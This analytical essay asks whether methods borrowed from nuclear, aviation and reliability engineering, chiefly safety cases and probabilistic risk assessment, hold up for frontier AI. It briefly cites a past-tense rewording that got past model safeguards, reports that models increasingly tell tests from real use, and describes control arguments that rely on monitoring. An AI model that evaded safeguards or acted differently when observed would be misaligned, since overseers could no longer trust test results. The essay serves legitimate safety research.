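# Borrowed Methods in AI Safety Arguments: Do Their Assumptions Still Hold?

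## What borrowing a method involves

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field is young, and many of its arguments use methods from older fields. Nuclear power and aviation supplied the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of events that lead to an accident. Reliability engineering, the study of how often products fail, supplied formulas for failure rates. Operations research, the mathematics of planning, supplied ways to prepare for the worst case, and criminal law supplied the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

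A method's source field is the field that developed it and normally uses it. An import is the use of the method's vocabulary, steps or formulas in an argument about AI. A condition of use is something that must be true of a system for the method's conclusions to follow. Even when the arithmetic is right and the evidence is reported honestly, an import can fail because a condition that holds for reactors or aircraft parts does not hold for AI models.

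### A batch of light bulbs

A manufacturer that wants to print a lifetime on a box of incandescent bulbs can't run every bulb until it fails, because it would have none left to sell. Instead, it tests a sample and predicts the lifetime of the rest. Under US energy rules, as FindLaw reproduces them, the manufacturer picks lamps at random from different months of production, and the lifetime is the operating time by which half the sample has failed. Under the test method in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Part 430, Subpart B, Appendix R* (2018), the lamps run at their rated voltage and only the hours when they are on count. The current lamp rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lets the manufacturer state any lifetime up to the sample's median.

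Suppose the median is 1,000 hours. The prediction is that about half the bulbs in the batch will have failed after 1,000 hours of use, and it is a good prediction for a customer whose supply matches the rated voltage. A filament's life falls very steeply as voltage rises:

life in use ≈ rated life × (actual voltage ÷ rated voltage)^−k, with k between about 12 and 16.

In a house where the supply voltage is 5 per cent too high, half the bulbs will have failed after roughly 460 to 560 hours. The test's sample was random and its count was correct, but the prediction is off by a factor of about two because one condition of use did not hold. A change at the factory could cause a similar error, since a 1 per cent variation in the filament's diameter shortens its life by about a quarter.

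Testing more bulbs would not have helped. For wattage, the eCFR rule allows for chance differences between the sample and the batch by using a 95 per cent confidence limit, which moves closer to the sample's average as the sample grows. This margin does not widen to account for a customer running the bulbs at the wrong voltage.

A second condition is that failures are statistically independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, so their probabilities can be multiplied. If each of two bulbs in a stairwell has a 10 per cent chance of failing this month, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the bulbs usually fail because a power surge destroys both at once, the chance is close to 10 per cent. Bench tests also depend on independence. If one surge destroys twenty sample lamps in an afternoon, the manufacturer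 learns very little about the individual lamps, because all twenty failures had the same cause.

The prediction also covers only some failure modes, meaning particular ways in which a system or safeguard can fail. In a bulb, the main one is that the filament sags under its own weight until it breaks. Another is a leak in the glass that lets air reach the hot wire. Testing bulbs on a steady bench provides a lot of information about sagging but almost none about what happens when someone drops a bulb.

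Reliability engineers treat all this as routine. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, has a section on assumptions and how to test them, and NIST also covers how to project reliability from a test to the conditions of actual use. An engineer who knows the voltage in the high-voltage house can correct the forecast with the formula above, but only because somebody measured how filament life depends on voltage.

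### A term, a procedure, a formula

What people borrow may be a term, a procedure, or a formula or number, and the checking grows in that order.

Someone who calls a company's content filters "defence in depth" has borrowed a term. Readers need to know what the term means in its new setting, but little else matters as long as nobody draws a conclusion from the word alone. Working out the meaning can still take some work. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety researchers at the University of York, discuss a Google DeepMind safety framework that provided for a "safety case" to keep the number of incidents below a set level. Any number above zero seems too many when the harms in question include biological weapons. The researchers suggest reading "incident" as an occasion on which a safeguard is triggered, in which case several safeguards would still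 have to fail before anyone came to harm.

When the borrowed method is a procedure, each step needs something to apply to in the new field. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant flow by flow and uses prompt words to imagine deviations, such as no flow, too much flow or the wrong substance. The engineers know what the flow ought to be, so "too much" has a definite meaning. Nobody has written down the right output of a general-purpose AI model for every request. McDermid and colleagues, who would like to see HAZOP adapted for such models, concede that deviations are easier to define for a conventional system because its scope is narrow, and they leave the adaptation to future research. A HAZOP on an AI system might still be worth running before that research is done, because it produces a list of possible hazards that people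 can examine one at a time.

A formula or number offers no such protection, because the source field's facts are already built into it. The exponent of 12 to 16 summarises how hot filaments behave. An LED has no filament, but anyone can put its voltage into the formula and get a lifetime out. Numbers carry the same risk. McDermid and colleagues compare the targets of traditional safety engineering, which might be one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, with tests in which jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) succeeded tens of per cent of the time. They conclude that whether the gap is as large as it looks depends on the context of use. An attempted jailbreak is a different unit from an hour of flight, and the harm from a successful one depends on who made it and what they got.

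A borrowed method can also require several kinds of checks at once. Using a formula for failure rates requires checking that "failure" means the same thing in both fields (a question about a term), that failures were counted in a comparable way (a question about a procedure), and that the formula's mathematical assumptions, such as independence, hold. A paper that borrows a method rigorously states its conditions of use, tests whether they hold for AI, and changes the method where they fail. Borrowing is shallow when a paper takes the method's name or result without checking those conditions.

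### Why AI safety borrows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, includes many borrowed methods in its tables of risk management methods, such as safety cases, probabilistic risk assessment, defence in depth, and the "bowtie" diagram, which maps where controls could stop an accident or limit its effects. The report describes these methods without recommending them, calls risk management for general-purpose AI "nascent", and warns that not every method will suit every developer. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), advised more directly that risk management strategies from other domains can be applied to general-purpose AI, though translating them "can be difficult".

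AI safety is a young field, so it has reason to start with methods that already work elsewhere. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that rigorous risk modelling helped make nuclear power and aviation dramatically safer, and argues that AI should follow. AI safety researchers also study catastrophes that have never happened, so they cannot simply count past cases. The 2026 report finds that the evidence on risks that may come from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

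*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that the EU's AI Act and the new national AI safety institutes may also have created a demand for practical, risk-based guidance. Officials already know the older methods. The 2025 edition notes that some nuclear regulators require reactor operators to produce probabilistic risk assessments and keep the estimated risks below fixed thresholds. This lets a public body set the acceptable level of risk in terms that outsiders can follow.

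These are good reasons to borrow, but they don't show that the conditions of use hold, and the lack of past cases makes that harder to find out. A bulb maker can check a forecast by waiting a year and counting dead bulbs, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, so confidence in the estimate depends more on its assumptions.

The condition for using defence in depth is part of its definition. The 2026 report defines it as multiple *independent* and overlapping layers of defence, and illustrates it with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which fail for largely different reasons. The report also warns that even separately developed AI models may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Anyone using one model to check another therefore has to test whether the two are independent.

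### Upstream and downstream safety

The bulb had a rated voltage and a socket to go in. Many claims about AI safety have no equivalent because developers assess a general model before anyone has settled what it will be used for. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, as opposed to "downstream" safety, where engineers assess a system in a known context of use.

Their example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot, whose dangers and remedies depend on where it is used. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply and take great care over the control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

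Downstream safety or reliability claims therefore come with an operating envelope, the stated range of users, inputs, tools and surroundings they cover. A self-driving car's envelope includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Within an operating envelope, engineers can start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace it back through failure modes to a cause such as a sticking valve.

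Upstream work starts from what a model can do. Developers test whether it could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or automate a cyberattack, and they use red teams, experts who try to find its weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues point out that these capabilities are neither hazards nor failure modes in downstream vocabulary. A model that could acquire computing resources and run extra copies of itself might use them to draw cats or to search for signs of cancer. An engineer trained in the downstream tradition cannot say how dangerous such a capability is without knowing the application.

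Traditional engineering has met a smaller version of this problem. Car makers' standards allow a "safety element out of context", a part that engineers analyse before they know which vehicle it will go into. One of the three York researchers advised on such a part, an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only, and covering every layout proved more complex than analysing an actual design. While a motor has only a handful of possible layouts, a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list, and users can adapt it after release.

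Upstream assessment still has value. If somebody steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the danger extends beyond any one application, and a shipping or medical regulator would have no reason to look for it. McDermid and colleagues conclude that upstream safety contributes to downstream safety but is also a subject in its own right, which leaves room for the dispute over whether AI safety belongs to safety engineering at all.

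Traditional safety engineering developed its methods downstream, but much of the argument about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is upstream. Anyone who borrows a method therefore has to specify an operating envelope or defend the claim for every realistic setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) is careful to say that "in some deployment contexts" frontier AI systems fit the basic definition of a safety-critical system, one whose failure could kill people or cause significant property damage.

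### Four questions to ask of an import

Philosophers of science have fuller theories of how analogies and models carry over between fields, but four plain questions expose most of the trouble:

1. What does the method do in its source field?
2. What does it assume there?
3. How does the argument about AI use it?
4. What follows where an assumption fails?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 test conversations with a model, finds no harmful answers, and announces with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of conversations with the public will produce one. This calculation comes from quality control, where it gives an upper limit on the defect rate when a sample contains no defects. If the true rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same population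 as the cases the claim covers, which here are all future conversations between the public and the model.

That second assumption fails because some members of the public will look for wording that gets round the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough. It also finds that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use, whereas a bulb's filament burns the same way in both. The company therefore has to drop the figure of 0.3 per cent. It still knows that the model gave no harmful answer in those 1,000 conversations, and it could justify a new figure by narrowing the envelope, for instance to one internal tool whose real conversations it samples at random. That figure would hold for as long as the model and the staff's use of it stay the same.

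## Safety cases: from nuclear plants to frontier models

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies for their most capable models both provide for safety cases, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked on them since 2024. The method comes from British nuclear regulation, where a company starts arguing that a plant is acceptably safe long before it is built.

### How a nuclear operator argues for safety

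The company that runs the plant writes the safety case and is responsible for it. Under *Safety cases*, the guide that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, the company first searches systematically for hazards and for faults that could lead to an accident. It estimates how likely each fault is and how bad the consequences would be. It then works out what the plant must always be able to do, such as carry heat away from the fuel after a shutdown, and shows that the equipment and staff can do it. UK law also requires the company to make the remaining risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so it must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The analysis also produces rules for the staff, such as operating limits and maintenance requirements.

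A safety case has three layers: claims about the plant, evidence (test results, calculations and records), and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose the claim is that a backup pump will start in a power cut, and the evidence is a record of 200 successful test starts. The record supports the claim only if the tests used the same kind of pump, started it cold and ran it on the emergency supply. Once the engineers have written this down as an argument, a reviewer can check which supply the tests used.

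Engineers often draw the layers as a chart. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold the claims, parallelograms hold the strategies for breaking claims into smaller ones, and the lowest level points to data or results. Researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard did the foundational work on such notations in the 1990s, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, *Safety Cases*, 2021).

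The case changes as the plant does. At the early design stage it consists mostly of intentions and principles, and by the time the plant operates it needs complete arguments and evidence. ONR wants an adequate case before each new stage begins, so that nobody starts building a layout that rules out safe operation. If the designers assume something about how staff will run the plant, they record it for the people who must make it true. Modifications and new fault analysis reopen the case. Even the first version needs an outline of how the plant will be taken apart.

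*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, though the 2021 history traces the practice back to the 1950s. The regulator set goals and left operators to work out how to meet them, reasoning that the people who build and run a system know it best and that detailed rules go out of date. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after two accidents in the same period. The latest sector to adopt them was high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

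### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but its writers had missed the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later discussed his findings in a lecture to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He explained that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped to write it, and very few of them knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session while 40 per cent of the risks were not closed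 off or properly mitigated, including the fatal combination of fuel and very hot pipes in a bay with no fire suppression.

According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people doing the work had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", a culture in which people produce documents declaring a system safe while it remains as dangerous as before. He found the same habits across military safety cases, and noted that Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness at that inquiry complained of auditors who chased paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

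Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted them shorter, written in-house with the help of front-line staff, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The military kept the old name, and its aviation manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod to teach the common pitfalls. The nuclear industry has had the problem too. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a simpler guide from the regulator, meant to help operators return their cases to the original purpose of running plants safely rather than satisfying regulatory process.

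### The move to AI

Two papers from 2024 did the most to bring the method into AI safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a framework modelled on an older engineering method that examines a system's possible failures part by part. The developer describes the AI systems and their setting, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then examines each subsystem separately, and finally considers how the subsystems might cause harm together.

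Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model might be able to cause one, but outside measures such as monitoring would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause one even if it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order as models became more powerful.

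In October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out four components of a safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI*: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They included a sketch of a case for an assistant open to anyone with a free online account. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and for a set amount of further training. Once progress has used up these allowances, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

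The UK AI Security Institute adopted safety cases as a research agenda the same year. *Safety Cases*, by its researchers Hilton, Buhl and two colleagues, argues that the method can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and lists open questions about how to do so. Three of the four, Benjamin Hilton, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving, also helped write a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control argument.

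A hospital or bank that builds a product on a frontier model could use the developer's safety case as one part of its own. But developers do not currently make such cases available, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Companies do publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and the steps taken against them. Anthropic has also issued a 104-page "risk report", organised by type of catastrophe, that informs its decisions about releasing models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed commentary on the report, criticises it for leaving out some risks and suggests adding a section to explain the omissions.

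Such documents contain much of the evidence that a safety case would need, but they amount to one only if they also contain an argument that the evidence is sufficient. The forum essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* found that no company's framework at the time came close to clearly committing to produce cases that would justify high confidence. It put the chance that companies would succeed in making such cases at below 20 per cent if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years.

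### What happens if the techniques stay behind

In March 2026 three safety researchers at York, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, published a critique of this work, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They reconstruct the reasoning behind the import as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries therefore offer techniques that can carry over to frontier AI.
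3. So developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

The industries' experience supports the argument's conclusion only if at least one of the relevant techniques carries over. Similarly, a successful drug trial doesn't support using a version of the drug without its active ingredient.

This is sound but incomplete, because the AI papers do import some of the techniques, including GSN and the part-by-part analysis of failures. Buhl and colleagues also give reasons to use the method that don't depend on precedent: writing out an argument exposes its gaps, and detailed rules are hard to draft for a technology that changes quickly and that its developers understand better than any regulator. The important questions are which techniques the AI papers left out and whether the method still works without them.

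The first omission the York researchers identify is safety work during development, since the AI papers mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, with tests as only one step. An AI developer could likewise filter material about weapons out of the training data, for instance, or assess before building a model whether it would be dangerous to use a design whose reasoning people cannot follow. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, but they also recommend that auditors keep checking a case after release and revoke certification if new evidence undermines it, so the complaint is much stronger about the period before release than the period after.

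Hilton and colleagues do consider the earlier stages, and suggest a separate "pretraining safety case" for the first and largest phase of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls this another mistake because it splits up a lifecycle whose stages depend on each other. Nuclear practice is more permissive than this objection implies. ONR accepts several cases on one site and expects the case to develop stage by stage, provided the connections are clear and each stage's assumptions are carried into the next. A pretraining case could meet that standard if its writers recorded, say, that the model's safety depended on keeping certain data out of later training too.

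The York researchers also object to the way Clymer and colleagues revived "risk cases". They point out that the defence ministry reviewed and rejected the idea, and that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues want both. But the two proposals share little except the name. Haddon-Cave's risk case was a slimmer safety case under a new title. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a second document arguing that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. The ministry's decision to keep the old title is therefore not evidence against what Clymer and colleagues propose. Haddon-Cave also endorsed a warning by the York engineer Tim Kelly that too few people have the skills to challenge a safety case, a gap that an opposing document would fill.

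The most damaging finding is that the template for cyberattacks has no argument connecting its evidence to its claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. This omission counts against both justifications for borrowing the method. The template lacks the part that distinguishes a safety case from a file of test results, and nobody can find gaps in reasoning that has not been written down.

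### A cyberattack claim, with and without the argument

Suppose a company wants to release a small model and claims that the model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The company's evidence is that the model completed only 2 (4 per cent) of 50 test tasks, each imitating part of an attack. A reader who sees only the claim and the score will probably be reassured.

An assurance engineer would ask what attack the company had in mind, who would carry it out, and why failing these tasks means being unable to help. The answers might look like this:

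| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | The public uses the model through the company's website. The model cannot run code, and its weights stay on the company's servers. |
| Hazardous event | A person with basic programming skills uses the model to shut down a hospital's network. |
| Argument | The attacker must get in, gain an administrator's rights, spread through the network and disable the backups. A novice needs the model's help with every step. The model fails every task for the last three, so the attack fails. |
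| Evidence | Results for each step, including results after testers trained the model on worked examples of the tasks. |
| Assumptions | The tasks are no harder than the real steps. The testers get as much out of the model as attackers would. Attackers have no easier route. |
| Triggers for revision | The company lets the model run code or trains it further, better scaffolding appears, somebody steals the weights, or a year passes. |

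The argument follows Clymer and colleagues' structure for inability arguments. Testers identify strategies for causing harm, design tasks that stand in for them, and try hard to get the model to succeed. Several of the triggers adapt the allowances in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

Writing the case out shows that the company's original claim, which covered anyone, is false, even though the score hasn't changed. Both tasks the model completed belong to the first step, getting in. A novice would still be stuck at the second step, but a skilled criminal could use the model to get into many more hospitals and do the rest alone. The company can either restrict its claim to novices, and still have to address skilled criminals, or add safeguards and make a control argument. If a model could complete all four steps, only the second option would remain.

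The table also shows that the company could have considered leaving the relevant material out of the training data if its engineers had written down the hazardous event before training. Making that change after the test results arrive is expensive.

None of this proves that the assumptions are true. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers are unlikely to think of every strategy, and have to argue that the testers are good enough compared with the attackers. But an outside expert who doubts this can now dispute a specific statement.

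### Replies from the AI side

The AI researchers had already admitted much of this. Buhl and colleagues describe the methodology as early-stage. They say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems, and that their own sketch would not be sufficient even for near-term models. It would be unfair to judge such sketches by the standard of a licensed reactor, but that objection is weaker once a company relies on a similar document to release a product.

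A second reply is that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Buhl and colleagues accept that its setting will often be open-ended use by a large number of people. This explains why the AI papers concentrate on capabilities, but not why a claim should go without an argument. The developer in the example needed only one hazardous event to write an argument.

Adapting a safety method is legitimate, and the York researchers agree that frontier AI needs new techniques. Anyone who borrows a method rigorously would say which parts they drop and why. Clymer and colleagues partly do this when they say they are setting aside decisions about training.

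*Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make it harder to find out what is true, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't, and the Nimrod's safety case is a good example. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is really criticising the AI version.

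That reply has some force, since engineers wrote the Nimrod's safety case decades after designing the aircraft, too late to shape the design. But if every safety case that fails is dismissed as improper, no failure can count against the method. In practice, companies have to work with safety cases written by people under commercial pressure. An opposing document like the one Clymer and colleagues propose would address Greenblatt's worry more directly than starting the safety case earlier, because it would give someone a reason to look for bad news.

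### A whole-system alternative

Habli and colleagues at York had already proposed the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They treat the AI model as one part of a larger system and connect four smaller arguments. In one, they weigh safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. Another covers the whole system, including human oversight. Of the remaining two, one covers AI models trained for a specific purpose and the other covers general-purpose models and their dangerous capabilities.

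In one example, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One clinical hazard is that it might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The developers penalise the model for such recommendations during training, and the safety case links the clinical claim about this hazard to that technical objective. If doctors later revise their view of the hazard, the engineers can see which part of the training to reconsider.

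Habli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to catastrophic misuse, such as a non-expert using a model to help make a biological weapon. They argue that the model alone cannot cause this harm, because it also requires a person with the intent and the materials. This opens up more places to intervene, but it is limited reassurance for a developer with millions of users, since some of them may have both.

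The proposal would suit a hospital or bank that builds on somebody else's model. The hospital or bank could argue that its own system is safe in a known setting and take the argument about the general-purpose model from the developer. Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not supply that argument.

### How good is the record?

The York researchers' critique and the papers they criticise both appeal to the experience of older industries, but that experience is weaker evidence than either side's argument needs. Habli and two York colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether safety cases are effective in 2021 and called it poor. The main study relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners reported their own experience, and accounts of successful large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge the lack of much empirical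 evidence.

Supporters of safety cases can point to the North Sea. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) observes that offshore oil had recurring major accidents, which stopped after safety cases came in. But the comparison has no control group, and the regime followed a disaster that gave every operator other reasons to take more care.

The critics' evidence is no better. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but spend little time making anything safer, and it uses the Nimrod as its example. One bad case shows that the method can fail, but not how often. Habli and colleagues stress that most safety work suffers from the same lack of evidence, because companies rarely share their safety cases and there are hardly any controlled studies. They think the useful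 question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives, such as detailed rules for each industry, and how.

Safety cases may be easier to compare with prescriptive checklists in AI than in nuclear power, because developers release new models far more often than anyone builds a reactor. A developer could have one team write a safety case for a model while another works through a checklist. Once the model was in use, the developer could count the failure modes each team had missed.

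## Probabilistic risk assessment and the numbers put on catastrophe

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a system is to fail and how bad the failure would be. They list the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each event, and combine the results into an overall figure. Some AI safety researchers want similar estimates of the risk of AI-assisted attacks, and even of humans losing control of AI altogether.

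### Two pumps and a shared valve

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that needs constant cooling. If the main cooling stops, two emergency pumps should start. Either pump can cool the tank alone, but both send their water through the same valve. If the emergency cooling fails too, a relief valve should release the pressure before the tank bursts.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. Suppose a tank's main cooling stops. At the first branch, the emergency cooling either works or fails, and at the second, the relief valve either opens or sticks. The tank bursts only on the path where both fail.

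A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR. The emergency cooling fails if the shared valve sticks OR if pump A AND pump B fail to start. Suppose maintenance records show that each pump fails on 2 per cent of starts and the shared valve sticks 0.1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, then:

chance that both pumps fail = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

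chance that the emergency cooling fails ≈ 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014

The plant loses its main cooling about once in ten years, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred, so:

bursts per year ≈ 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.01 = 0.0000014

That is about one burst in 700,000 years. The trees also help the engineers decide what to fix. A third pump would cut the risk from 1.4 to 1.0 in a million per year. Halving the failures of the shared valve would cut it to 0.9 in a million, probably for less money.

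All this depends on a reasonably complete list of accident sequences. If the engineers left out a fire that would stop the main cooling, disable both pumps and jam the relief valve, and such a fire happens once in 10,000 years, the true risk is about 70 times their estimate. They also need failure data for the components, and a design that stays the same long enough that the data still describe it.

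### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was. A modern reactor had thousands of safety components (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Rasmussen's team produced the *Reactor Safety Study* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], 1975), or WASH-1400, which the NRC describes as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. The study estimated the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG).

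The commission then appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), called the method sound and recommended using it more widely, but found errors in the study. The study overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. It also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards, and so underestimated the danger they posed.

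The reviewers could not tell which errors were larger, so they declined to say whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimate, but couldn't say by how much. In a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

The power industry was less willing to agree. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis review with those of the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic, and too optimistic by a factor of four at most. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with operating experience, the institute also denied that the error bounds were necessarily "greatly understated".

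Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no fault tree or event tree can be mathematically complete. Analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out is small. The reviewers weren't convinced that Rasmussen's team had shown this for fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start.

The study's ranking of dangers was more useful than its estimate of total risk. It had identified small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error as important sources of risk, and the reviewers complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, in March 1979, all three contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

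### Adapting the method to AI

An engineer can look up how often a pump fails, but a neural network has no separate parts with their own failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) gives this as one reason to change the method. It adds that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never thought of, and that fine-tuning or a new release can change how the system makes decisions. These differences undermine all three conditions that the chemical plant met.

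Their remedy is to give up precise probabilities. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace pathways from these to harm in society. They then place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood and a band of severity, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. For likelihood, they use this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse)

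The formula is valid even if the steps are not independent, because each probability is conditional on the previous step. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. Developers can test whether a capability exists, but Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests establish only a minimum, because a tester who fails to get a dangerous result hasn't shown that nobody else could. Estimates of the chances of misuse and of harm come mostly from expert judgement, though assessors can draw on past incidents and on trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task.

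If experts place each of the three factors between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, multiplying them puts the probability of the scenario between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. If a regulator had set the limit at 1 in 10,000, the assessment could not show whether the system met it. Wisakanto and colleagues borrow the method rigorously, because they say which conditions fail and change the procedure, but nobody has the data needed to narrow the estimates.

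*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (December 2025) describes a more direct way to use test results. In a study by Malcolm Murray, cybersecurity experts looked at the tasks a model could solve and estimated the chance that attackers with such a model would complete a particular step of an attack. This method relies on the experts' judgement to link the model's measured score to real attacks.

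Published estimates also tend to neglect dependence between steps, according to the paper. Suppose an attack has two steps. Ten per cent of attackers are skilled and complete each step half the time, while the rest complete each step 5 per cent of the time. The average success rate for each step is 9.5 per cent, and multiplying the two averages gives a 0.9 per cent chance of completing both. The correct figure is 2.7 per cent, because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled.

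To avoid this mistake, the paper recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the probability of each event to the factors that influence it, such as the attacker's skill. Where the causes are unclear, analysts can use copulas, functions that describe how strongly risks tend to occur together. Both methods require estimates of how the events or risks are related, and for AI most of those would be expert judgements too.

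The paper's most important argument is that probabilistic estimates aren't enough on their own. It surveys nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine these estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident seems. For example, a regulator might require the chemical tank to survive a loss of cooling with one pump out of service, even if that pump has never failed.

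The paper recommends the same combination for AI, but acknowledges that current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees because they emerge from training rather than being designed piece by piece. It calls for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe. Until that research succeeds, AI developers who adopt the probabilistic part are relying on it more heavily than the older industries did.

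### What testing without failures can prove

Developers could try to replace the experts' judgements with more testing. The calculation for 1,000 clean test conversations, which gave an upper limit of 0.3 per cent, works for any number of independent trials. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

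p ≈ 3/n

To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million representative trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

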